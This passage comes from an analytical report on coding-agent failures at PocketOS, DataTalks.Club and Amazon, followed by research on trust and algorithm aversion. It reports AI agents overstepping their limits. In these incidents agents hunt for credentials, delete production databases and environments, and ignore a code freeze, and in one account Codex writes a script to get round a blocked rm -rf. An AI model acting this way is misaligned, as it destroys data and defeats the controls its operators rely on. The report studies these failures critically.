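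The PocketOS case largely supports this reading. Railway treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request, so a faulty script with the same token would have done the same damage. A token without access to the production volume would have prevented it. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) therefore recommends narrower tokens, separate backups, and treating written rules for an agent as guidance only.

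But access control explains only why the request succeeded, not why the agent sent it. The token had been just as powerful before that Friday, and no one at PocketOS had deleted the database with it. A developer with a login problem in staging is unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and then delete a disk. An agent might, so an old token with too many permissions becomes more dangerous once a team starts using agents. As the offline rebuilds by Wang and colleagues showed, the damage depends on both the hazard and the agent's behaviour, but a team can remove the hazard itself.

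The DataTalks.Club case fits the objection less well. Grigorev was entitled to delete anything in his account, and the agent ran a command that he had seen and allowed. A commenter in dsr12's Hacker News thread (2026) on his post identified a different ordinary failure, which was not reading the plan before applying it. The commenter said that Terraform separates the two steps for that purpose, whether a person or a bot is running it. Several of the other causes were Grigorev's own, including the forgotten state file, the shared setup and the skipped prompts. The agent unpacked the production state into the working folder and then proposed the destroy command. Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have done those two things in a row by hand, because he knows exactly what the result would be.

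Tighter access would still have saved the platform, and Grigorev now recommends it for serious systems. He cites a Twitter post in which a user had blocked rm -rf, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation, and OpenAI's Codex wrote a Python script that deleted them anyway. Withholding production credentials prevents such workarounds because the agent then has no way to reach the production system. But for his own one-person project, Grigorev decided that separate AWS accounts were not worth the overhead.

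## Amazon, 2025–2026: outages, new review rules and a disputed cause

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane could each change how they used agents without asking anyone. Amazon employs thousands of software engineers and makes a coding agent, Kiro, which it sells to customers and wants its own staff to use. In 2026, press reports linked AI tools to outages at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and then on its shopping site. The company tightened its engineering rules after both episodes but publicly rejected much of the reporting on the cause.

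### An agent rebuilds a live system

In November 2025, two senior Amazon executives signed a memo promoting the company's coding tool, Kiro, over competitors' tools, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). One was Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shopping site and dealt with its outages four months later.

Four people told the Financial Times that AWS engineers let the agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use in mid-December. They said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that the system runs on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account.

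The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. In a blog post on 20 February 2026, Amazon said the interruption affected only this service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. An outage of a spending dashboard in mainland China would normally attract little notice, but the Financial Times story about it spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a technology news aggregator, according to GeekWire. The failure was vivid because an agent had apparently caused it, not because of the damage, which was small.

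Amazon blamed user error, telling The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and the engineers in this case did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. The two accounts are fairly consistent, but as in the PocketOS case, neither explains why the agent chose to delete a working environment.

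Amazon did not deny in these replies that Kiro had made the change. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but gave no figures. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Someone may have switched off the permission prompts or approved the deletion, but neither side has said which.

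### A bad week for the shopping site

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site began showing incorrect delivery times at checkout. According to internal documents that Business Insider cited and NDTV summarised, the fault produced about 1.6 million errors and led to 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March, a worse outage left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for up to six hours. According to the same documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, and the cause was a production change deployed without formal documentation and approval.

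*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents within a week. On 10 March, Treadwell devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to them. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning single faults had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting.

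The story then spread as one about AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that a security consultant posted that Amazon was holding a mandatory meeting "about AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk replied "Proceed with caution". But if the internal figures are right, the outage linked to Q accounted for only about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. The rest were lost after someone skipped an approval step, which none of the reports attribute to an AI tool.

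### What Amazon disputes

On 11 March, Amazon published a second post correcting the Financial Times. The table lists the main claims from both episodes alongside the company's replies.

| Reported claim | Basis | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's changes interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours in December | Four unnamed people | There was a "brief" interruption, caused by a misconfigured role and not by AI |
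| A second AWS outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | Several unnamed employees | The event took place elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of retail outages | An internal briefing note, later edited | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Internal messages that the Financial Times saw | False |
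| A 90-day "code safety reset" covers about 335 retail systems | Internal documents that Business Insider saw | The March post does not mention it |

Amazon's statements confirm the December interruption, the excessive permissions and the involvement of AI tools in one incident in each episode. The 13-hour figure and the account of the decision to delete the environment come from unnamed sources. Amazon reviews incidents internally through a process called Correction of Error, but The Stack found that only about one full postmortem a year becomes public. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account of the cause.

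The claim that only one March incident involved AI covers outages from a single week, whereas the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, so both could be accurate. The person who removed the reference to AI may have found it wrong or merely embarrassing, and it is unclear from the reports which.

An AI tool could still have contributed even if "None involved AI-written code" is true. In the one incident that Amazon concedes, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's post originally said the advice came from "an agent", in the wording Roytburg quotes, and now says "an AI tool". In both versions, the tool's advice affected the live site only through a person, who didn't catch the error. A permission prompt would have done little good, because the engineer already believed the advice. A second reviewer would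 have helped only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by asking where the advice came from.

### Two sets of new rules

After the December incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, staff training and other, unspecified safeguards. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer then starts an agent with the same permissions, the colleague may never see the agent's command to delete something. Narrower roles would address the cause Amazon named more directly, and may be among the unspecified safeguards.

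The March rules applied to the shopping site. According to NDTV, Treadwell announced a 90-day reset for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Engineers needed two people to review their work before changing the code. They also had to record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction", said it was temporary, and promised two kinds of longer-term safeguards: "deterministic" ones, which apply fixed rules, and "agentic" ones, in which AI does some of the checking.

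By this account, the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped to write it. This could explain how Amazon introduced new approval requirements and, in the same week, denied introducing any "for engineers working with AI tools". Its denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* was similarly specific. A spokesperson said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, so some of those changes could still have required it.

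Several outlets presented the sign-off rule as settled, as The Decoder did in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Given the flat denial, it is safer to treat the rule as unconfirmed. It may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped or softened at the meeting.

A rule for all changes fit the evidence better than a rule for AI-assisted ones. Senior sign-off on AI-assisted work might have caught the mistake of 2 March, but there is no evidence in the reports that it would have applied to the change three days later that lost 6.3 million orders. Requiring everyone to use the approval tool directly addresses the second failure.

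### One failure or several?

The AWS rule followed one small outage, or possibly two. In its February post, Amazon describes a single event and denies that any other affected AWS, but it told The Decoder that it added safeguards "following these events". Amazon said it acted to learn from the incident, not because the impact was large. This is a reasonable basis for a new rule, since the same excessive permissions might exist around a more important service. Whether the response was proportionate depends on how much delay the peer review adds, which Amazon hasn't disclosed.

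The March reset was a response to a run of failures, so it is weak evidence about how a company reacts to a single vivid one. Four severe incidents in a week are a better reason than one to revise an estimated failure rate, but only if the rate is for something the incidents have in common. Amazon says they were separate and unrelated. In that case, they shared a release process that let mistakes reach shoppers, and the reset targeted that process. If the first version of the briefing note was right and AI-assisted changes were a common factor, the reset would still have caught some of those changes, but only on the 335 systems it covered.

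Treadwell also set an end date, which helps keep the restriction from outlasting its purpose. But 90 days is a short time for judging whether rules against rare events have worked. If these systems had severe outages at random, once every 90 days on average, there would be a 37% chance of having none during a 90-day reset, even if the new rules did nothing. Amazon could learn more by counting the faulty changes that the extra reviewers caught, which are presumably much more common than outages.

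### Who was left to review?

Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a cloud-cost consultant and frequent critic of AWS, argued that mandatory peer review requires the people the company had been cutting, and compared this to firing the lifeguards and blaming the swimmers. A long-serving employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable" and said problems were piling up.

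The layoff totals don't show how many reviewers Amazon lost. According to Roytburg, the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, many of whom may not have reviewed code. The number of changes to review matters at least as much, and AI tools tend to increase it.

The two reported rules would also have distributed review work very differently. In a hypothetical team, one senior and five less experienced engineers each make eight changes a week, and each review takes half an hour. If the five use AI for all their changes and the senior engineer has to approve them, approvals take 20 hours, half of that engineer's week, and more as the others produce code faster. A two-reviewer rule takes more time in total, 48 hours, but the six can share it at eight hours each, four more than with one reviewer per change. That is a heavy load, but feasible for 90 days and a limited set of systems.

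People under that sort of pressure can comply with a review rule without reading much. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues were relying on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one anonymous engineer's account, but requiring a second signature would not by itself change that habit. Amazon's top security engineer apparently shares some of this doubt about human review. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that this engineer considers the usual model, in which a person approves each AI recommendation, broken because people are inconsistent. This was in June, about when the 90 days were due to end.

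### Targets that outlasted the outages

Amazon does not seem to have said publicly whether it lifted the reset on schedule, extended it or replaced it with the durable safeguards Treadwell had promised. Much more is publicly known about what later happened with the other half of its policy, the effort to get engineers to use more AI.

That effort continued after the outages. In May, employees described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon had told them that their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers watched it anyway. Late that month, Analytics Insight's *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’* still reported a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week. The press reports that give this figure don't establish how strictly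 managers enforced the target.

A weekly-use target is compatible with stricter review, since an engineer can use an agent every day and still have two colleagues check the result. But the target rewards delegation whether or not the task needs it. An internal leaderboard called KiroRank scored staff on their activity in Kiro, and some gave agents needless tasks to raise their rank. One employee told 404 Media of cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Any needless session in which an agent can reach a live system adds a risk of damage without producing useful work.

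Amazon closed the leaderboard at the end of May. Treadwell told staff that it had been created with "good intentions", according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, while employees suspected the real reasons were the cheating and the cost, but neither explanation included the outages.

Amazon also opened Codex and Claude Code to its developers in 2026, after some had complained about limits on Claude Code, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. A spokesperson said that teams still primarily used Kiro and that 83% of engineers relied on it. These reports don't cover agents' permissions, but they give no sign of a general retreat from agents.

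In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of the amount of AI they use. The accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls token counts and adoption rates "deeply flawed" measures that can do harm as targets. Terkowitz lists higher costs and more complicated code among the harms, but not outages, so the revision looks more like a reaction to wasted money than a delayed response to the March outages. Terkowitz also writes that these measures still correlate well with results, and urges engineers who have not adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in the same season an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

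The memo makes it easier for an engineer to decline to use an agent. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, quotes its advice that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", and that engineers should document such cases and tell their managers. But the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. A team that cuts back after an agent damages its systems could end up in that percentile. A chart of adoption rates would not distinguish the team's caution from a refusal to learn the tools, so a manager would have to read the team's explanation.

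## Laboratory experiments: how trust falls and recovers after a machine errs

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all kept using coding agents after losing their data, and Amazon kept promoting such agents. In the best-known experiments on how people react to machine error, by contrast, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often switched to a human who made larger ones. The experiments also have a comparison group, which the incidents lack. Researchers randomly choose which participants see the errors, so if the groups later behave differently, the errors are probably the reason.

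### Five studies of forecasters

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers. They received details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile each one had reached in the class. A model built from the same kind of data also predicted these percentiles.

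The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of its own, with the same feedback. A third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice about whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

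The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and they were reluctant to use the model under each of three pay rules. Studies 3a and 3b were run online, with 410 and 1,036 participants, and switched the task to ranking US states by the number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw ten forecasts and then bet on a single one, which paid $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 returned to the admissions task, and its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, rather than their own.

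The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. The counts in the table come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, two reanalyses of the original data.

| What participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model, Study 1 | Bet on the model, Study 3b |
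|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly change what people chose. Seeing the model's mistakes cut the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. The share also fell significantly in Studies 3a and 4. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better overall. These people still bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although this difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

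### A justified loss of confidence and a bad bet

Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount but none disastrously so. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means they came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. At that rate, a participant who watched 15 forecasts saw about 12 misses. By contrast, a team that loses a database to a coding agent has usually seen a long run of useful work before that one catastrophe.

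Much of the loss of confidence was also justified. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was much closer to its actual rate. But they overestimated their own success rate, guessing 33% when participants managed about 14%. People who had seen both sets of forecasts still rated the model slightly above themselves on average (37% to 32%), yet 69 of the 90 bet on themselves.

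So participants overcorrected more by choosing a worse forecaster than by losing confidence in the model. A software team would make a similar mistake if it counted the faulty database changes its agent made but not those its developers made. High expectations add to the problem because they make an ordinary record look like failure. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly.

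The effect was much smaller in Study 3b, where the model's advantage was larger. The two studies also differed in other ways, including who took part, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably keep using an algorithm they had seen err if its advantage were large enough.

### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Researchers can learn little about recovery from a single bet, so they need to follow the same people through repeated decisions about how much to leave to a machine. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) did this in four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or through three automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

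Both temporary and continuous faults lowered operators' trust in the controllers, with the effect spread over several trials. Operators did not lose all trust, but their trust did not fully recover as soon as a fault ended.

Lee and Neville Moray described such changes in trust with a time-series model, which predicts trust on each trial partly from earlier trials. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report that adding trials further back than the previous one did not improve the model's fit. A fault could still affect trust for several trials, because trust on the previous trial already reflects what happened before it. Suppose 60% of any loss of trust carries over from one trial to the next. If nothing else goes wrong, a fault that lowers trust by 10 points would leave it 6 points down after one trial, 3.6 after two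 and less than 1 after five.

That pattern may not hold when the stakes are high. Raeth and Reising adapted the model for fighter pilots by adding danger as a factor and giving the simulated pilots a longer memory. They based the longer memory on the research literature rather than new trials, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Losing a production database resembles danger at least somewhat more than spoiling simulated milk does.

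Trust was also only part of what determined use. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. An operator who trusts a controller less may still leave it on if manual control seems worse. In *Trust in automation*, a review of this research, Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and things like workload can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

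The founders' behaviour fits this account well. Lemkin, who couldn't have built the app himself, went back to Replit despite his distrust. Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform, which he knew how to do by hand. If self-confidence matters as much for software teams as it did in the plant, then after a failure they are likely to cut delegation most for tasks they can easily do themselves, even if other tasks are riskier.

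In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so a loss of trust can lead to more checking instead of less use. A survey of developers would miss this if its only question were whether they had stopped using an agent. The extra checking may become less effective over time, because people get worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

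### One severe error at the start

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports the closest laboratory parallel to a single early disaster. Participants managed flood protection along a river by deciding how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds they forecast the water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and then learned the actual level. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost 30% of the participant's starting money. The other nine were good. All 87 people in the final sample saw the same forecasts, but 42 believed that the adviser was an algorithm and 45 believed that it was a human expert.

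The researchers measured how far each person moved their forecast towards the advice. Someone who first forecasts 100 cm, sees advice of 200 cm and settles on 140 cm has moved 40% of the way, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The average weight in the experiment was 0.36.

Between the first and second rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice did not fall detectably more than the weight they gave the expert's. From the second round to the tenth, the weight rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for people's initial expectations. These results suggest that people can regain trust in a machine after a bad first impression, and that they do so faster than with a human.

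The evidence is thin, though. The estimated difference immediately after the error was 0.007 with a standard error of 0.137, so the data are compatible with anything from an extra fall of about 0.26 for the algorithm to an extra fall of about 0.28 for the expert. Either would be a large effect, since the average weight was only 0.36. The comparison also lacks a group whose adviser made no error, so it does not show how much more people would have used the algorithm or the expert if the first forecast had been good.

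Two features of the experiment made trust easier to recover than it would be in many software teams. The screen displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could judge one terrible forecast against a longer record. Few software teams keep the logs needed to calculate a similar figure. Participants also kept receiving the advice even if they ignored it, so everyone saw it improve. A team that bans an agent can't see whether it has improved, so the team may never correct a mistaken belief about it. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

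The effect of an error may also depend on when it happens. In the Beta calculation for the worked example, one failure and 499 clean sessions give the same estimate whether the failure came first or last. Under the fading pattern from the milk plant, a failure would weigh heavily a week later but hardly count after a year. If people stop using the machine after a failure, an early failure does the most lasting damage, because they have had little good experience with it and get no more. Leffrang and colleagues gave everyone the bad forecast in the first round, so their results cannot show which of these descriptions is best.

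People may also fail to notice when an algorithm performs well. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) asked business practitioners to make a forecast by combining two others, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. Participants were less likely to recognise a better track record when it belonged to the algorithm, which needed a much larger lead than a human did before they saw it as better. If the same is true of agents, a long run of sessions without errors will restore less confidence than it should.

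### Mistakes that anyone can see

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such a mistake. Equally wrong answers that were harder to spot had less effect. This pattern held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task.

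In those two experiments, participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are uniquely unforgiving of machines. Another of the experiments directly repeated an influential earlier study and found algorithm aversion, and blatant mistakes seem to have contributed to it. The original result held up, but part of the reason may be how blatant the errors were, rather than that a machine made them.

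Deleting a database is about as obvious as a software error can be, while the rounding error in Lemkin's valuation calculator was hidden. If developers react as these participants did, they will restrict an agent more for the deletion than for the calculator error, even when the two are equally harmful. This can be reasonable, because an error that any beginner would avoid may reveal a gap in the agent's competence that a subtle error does not. But subtle errors are the ones that get past code review, and a policy based only on obvious failures won't address them.

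When Müller-Trede and colleagues increased participants' expertise in their first experiment, blatant mistakes had a weaker effect. This suggests that experienced developers would react less sharply than newcomers, although teaching someone an experimental task is very different from ten years of running databases.

How people react to an error also depends on who they think normally does the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm. In both cases, the one tested failed to identify 16 of 30 students who had gone on to drop out or fail. Participants rated the seriousness of the mistake and their concern on six-point scales. The algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and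 the human's 4.23 when participants had read that humans normally did this job, compared with 4.91 and 4.60 when they had read that algorithms normally did it.

The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people judged the human more harshly, while their view of the algorithm's mistake hardly changed. As coding agents become the usual way to write software, developers may hold human mistakes to a stricter standard without becoming much more forgiving of agents. They may still keep using the agents. In the same experiments, the framing especially affected which decision-maker people recommended for the future, and even produced a bias against erring humans where algorithms were the norm.

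Some failures also resemble broken promises, such as the database deletion during Lemkin's code freeze. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, by Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, examines betrayal aversion, which is people's dislike of being harmed by someone they trusted, beyond their dislike of the harm itself. A team is right to treat a broken instruction as evidence that instructions are a weak safeguard, but its sense of betrayal is not evidence of how often agents delete databases.

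### Is there a general dislike of algorithms?

Several recent experiments found little or no aversion to algorithms. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) reported three experiments with 841 participants in total. In the first, 211 people imagined investing part of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and the participant either kept or gave up the final decision. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments, both control and benefits influenced the choice, and their relative importance depended on whether the decision concerned money or dating.

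Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Kotzian and colleagues likewise found very limited aversion to algorithms among practitioners.

These results conflict with the 2015 studies less than they seem to. Participants read Schaap and colleagues' scenarios about an algorithm but did not watch it make mistakes. People in the 2015 control groups had not watched the model either, and most chose it. The lack of a general dislike of algorithms is therefore weak evidence of how people react after a failure. Reading about a failure also differs from seeing one, because people tend to give rare risks more weight when they are told about them than when they learn about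 them first-hand, a pattern called the description–experience gap.

A more serious objection, from Kotzian and colleagues, is that most of the 2015 studies required people to give up their own forecasts to use the model's, so what looks like aversion to algorithms may be attachment to one's own work. Attachment probably explains part of the effect, since people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant (Study 4) than when it was themselves (Study 1). But it cannot explain all of it, because in Study 4 seeing the model's errors still reduced the model's share of the bets.

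Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a different explanation from later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. People may accept a human's less consistent forecasts because they hope for an exceptionally good one. The 2015 data don't fit this well, since participants in every group of Study 3b thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast. In software teams, the coding agent would often be the riskier choice, because it offers large savings on most days along with a small chance of disaster. People with a taste for risk might therefore delegate too much.

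### The appeal of being able to adjust

In three further studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let some participants modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts before relying on them. These participants were considerably more likely than the others to choose the algorithm, and they got better results. The preference held even when they could make only very small changes, and the amount of change allowed made relatively little difference. People apparently wanted at least a little control over the result.

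Developers have a lot of this kind of control over coding agents. They can edit the code an agent writes, reject a change or ask for another attempt, which probably helps explain why everyday errors rarely drive them away. But if an agent deletes a database, they have nothing left to adjust unless somebody has a backup.

If a small amount of control is enough to make people comfortable, as the finding suggests, permission prompts may restore a team's willingness to delegate without making the agent much safer. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts, and Grigorev watched his agent propose the command that destroyed his platform. A team that turns prompts back on after a failure could therefore feel more cautious and then give the agent riskier work.

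### From forecasters to software teams

Participants in the 2015 studies had little to lose by abandoning the model. In Study 1, betting on themselves cost them an average of 40 cents. An agent may save a developer hours, and without one Lemkin would have had no app. Benefits that large should keep many people delegating after a failure that would have made them abandon a forecasting model. They can also keep people delegating when they should stop, but researchers cannot observe that mistake in experiments where the algorithm is always the better choice.

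Software teams also decide task by task, as Lee's operators did, rather than making one binding choice. They can withdraw an agent from production and restore it days later, so permanent rejection is less likely than the 2015 results suggest, though a formal ban could bring back the all-or-nothing choice.

Professional experience could either reduce or increase the loss of trust after an error. Developers can tell better than laboratory volunteers whether a failure came from a bad token or a bad agent. But they can also do the work themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be strongest among people at risk of being replaced by them.

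The experiments provide the least evidence about social pressure. The practitioners in the study by Kotzian and colleagues prepared forecasts for a superior and tended to assume that this superior was sceptical of algorithms, but the assumption did not affect how much they used them. The superior was imaginary and could not criticise them for an outage. At Amazon, weekly targets and, for a time, a leaderboard created pressure to use AI. Under such targets, an engineer who has lost confidence in an agent might keep using it and say nothing, and usage data would not show the loss of confidence.

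The biggest difference is that software teams can investigate an error and repair its cause. Participants in the forecasting studies could not find out why the model had misjudged an applicant and fix it; they could only keep the model or drop it. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants considered humans better than the model at learning from mistakes, which is a sensible reason to be stricter with a fixed formula. A coding agent may not learn from its mistake either, but the team can revoke its production token the same afternoon. None of these experiments offered such a narrow repair, so they cannot show how often people would choose one over giving up the machine.

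## Field studies of doctors and households after one bad outcome

Doctors whose patients come to harm and homeowners whose towns flood have much more at stake than the participants in the laboratory experiments did, and their later decisions leave records that researchers can follow for months or years. Four studies used such records to compare people's behaviour before and after a single event. None involves software, but they measure how far people moved from what they would probably have done anyway, which can't be measured from the agent incidents.

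### A patient bleeds on warfarin

Warfarin makes blood less likely to clot. Doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The drug's main danger is severe bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) used health records from Ontario to see whether doctors prescribed warfarin less often after one of their patients had a major bleed.

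The researchers found 530 doctors who had a patient bleed and had treated other patients with atrial fibrillation shortly before and after. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients discharged from hospital in the 90 days before the bleed with the first discharged in the 90 days after. Of the earlier patients, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of the later ones.

The researchers also looked at patients discharged later in the year, and ran the same analysis on doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. The table gives Choudhry and colleagues' odds ratios, adjusted for differences between patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds are the share of patients who get the drug divided by the share who don't. A ratio of 0.60 means the odds fell by 40%, which lowers a prescribing rate of 48% to about 36%.

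| Days after the event | Odds of warfarin after a bleed on warfarin | Odds of warfarin after a stroke without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

A general decline in warfarin use probably didn't cause the fall, because it should also have shown up among the doctors in the stroke analysis, and it didn't. This check was needed because each doctor served as his or her own comparison, so a general decline could have produced the same result. The doctors also kept prescribing ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart and blood-pressure drug, at about the same rate, which suggests they hadn't become warier of drugs in general.

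The cut in warfarin prescribing was probably an overcorrection. About 92% of the patients were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines of the time, and only half were getting warfarin even before the bleed. Clinical trials had already established the drug's benefits, and one more bleed adds almost nothing to that evidence. But the records can't show whether a particular patient should have had the drug. The reduction lasted at least until the study stopped following the doctors at the end of the year.

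### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors feel more regret over harm that follows from something they did, such as a bleed on warfarin they prescribed, than over harm that follows from something they didn't do, such as a stroke in a patient they didn't prescribe it to. They take this idea from the physician Alvan Feinstein, who called it the "chagrin factor". It would explain why the bleeds changed prescribing and the strokes apparently did not.

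Doctors may still have reacted to strokes, but slowly and mildly. The study was likely to detect a rise in the odds only if it was at least 30%, and the estimates for the second half of the year are rises of 22% and 23%. But a reaction as strong as the estimated reaction to bleeds would have meant odds ratios of about 1.65 in the two middle periods, which the confidence intervals exclude.

Software teams face a similar imbalance. When an agent deletes a database, everyone can see what happened and who allowed it. But if a team keeps agents away from a task and finishes two weeks late, or a tired developer makes a mistake that an agent would have avoided, hardly anyone records the restriction as the cause. Teams are likely to tighten their rules after an agent's failure more readily than they loosen them after a loss caused by not using one. Adoption targets like Amazon's create pressure in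 the opposite direction.

### In the delivery room and the emergency department

An obstetrician cannot choose to do nothing, because the baby will be born either vaginally or by caesarean section. The health economist Manasvini Singh studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two teaching hospitals and published the results in *Science* in 2021. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university at the time, a complication in a caesarean made the doctor 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next patient's baby vaginally. A complication in a vaginal delivery made a caesarean 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely for the next patient. The ranges reflect different versions of the statistical model.

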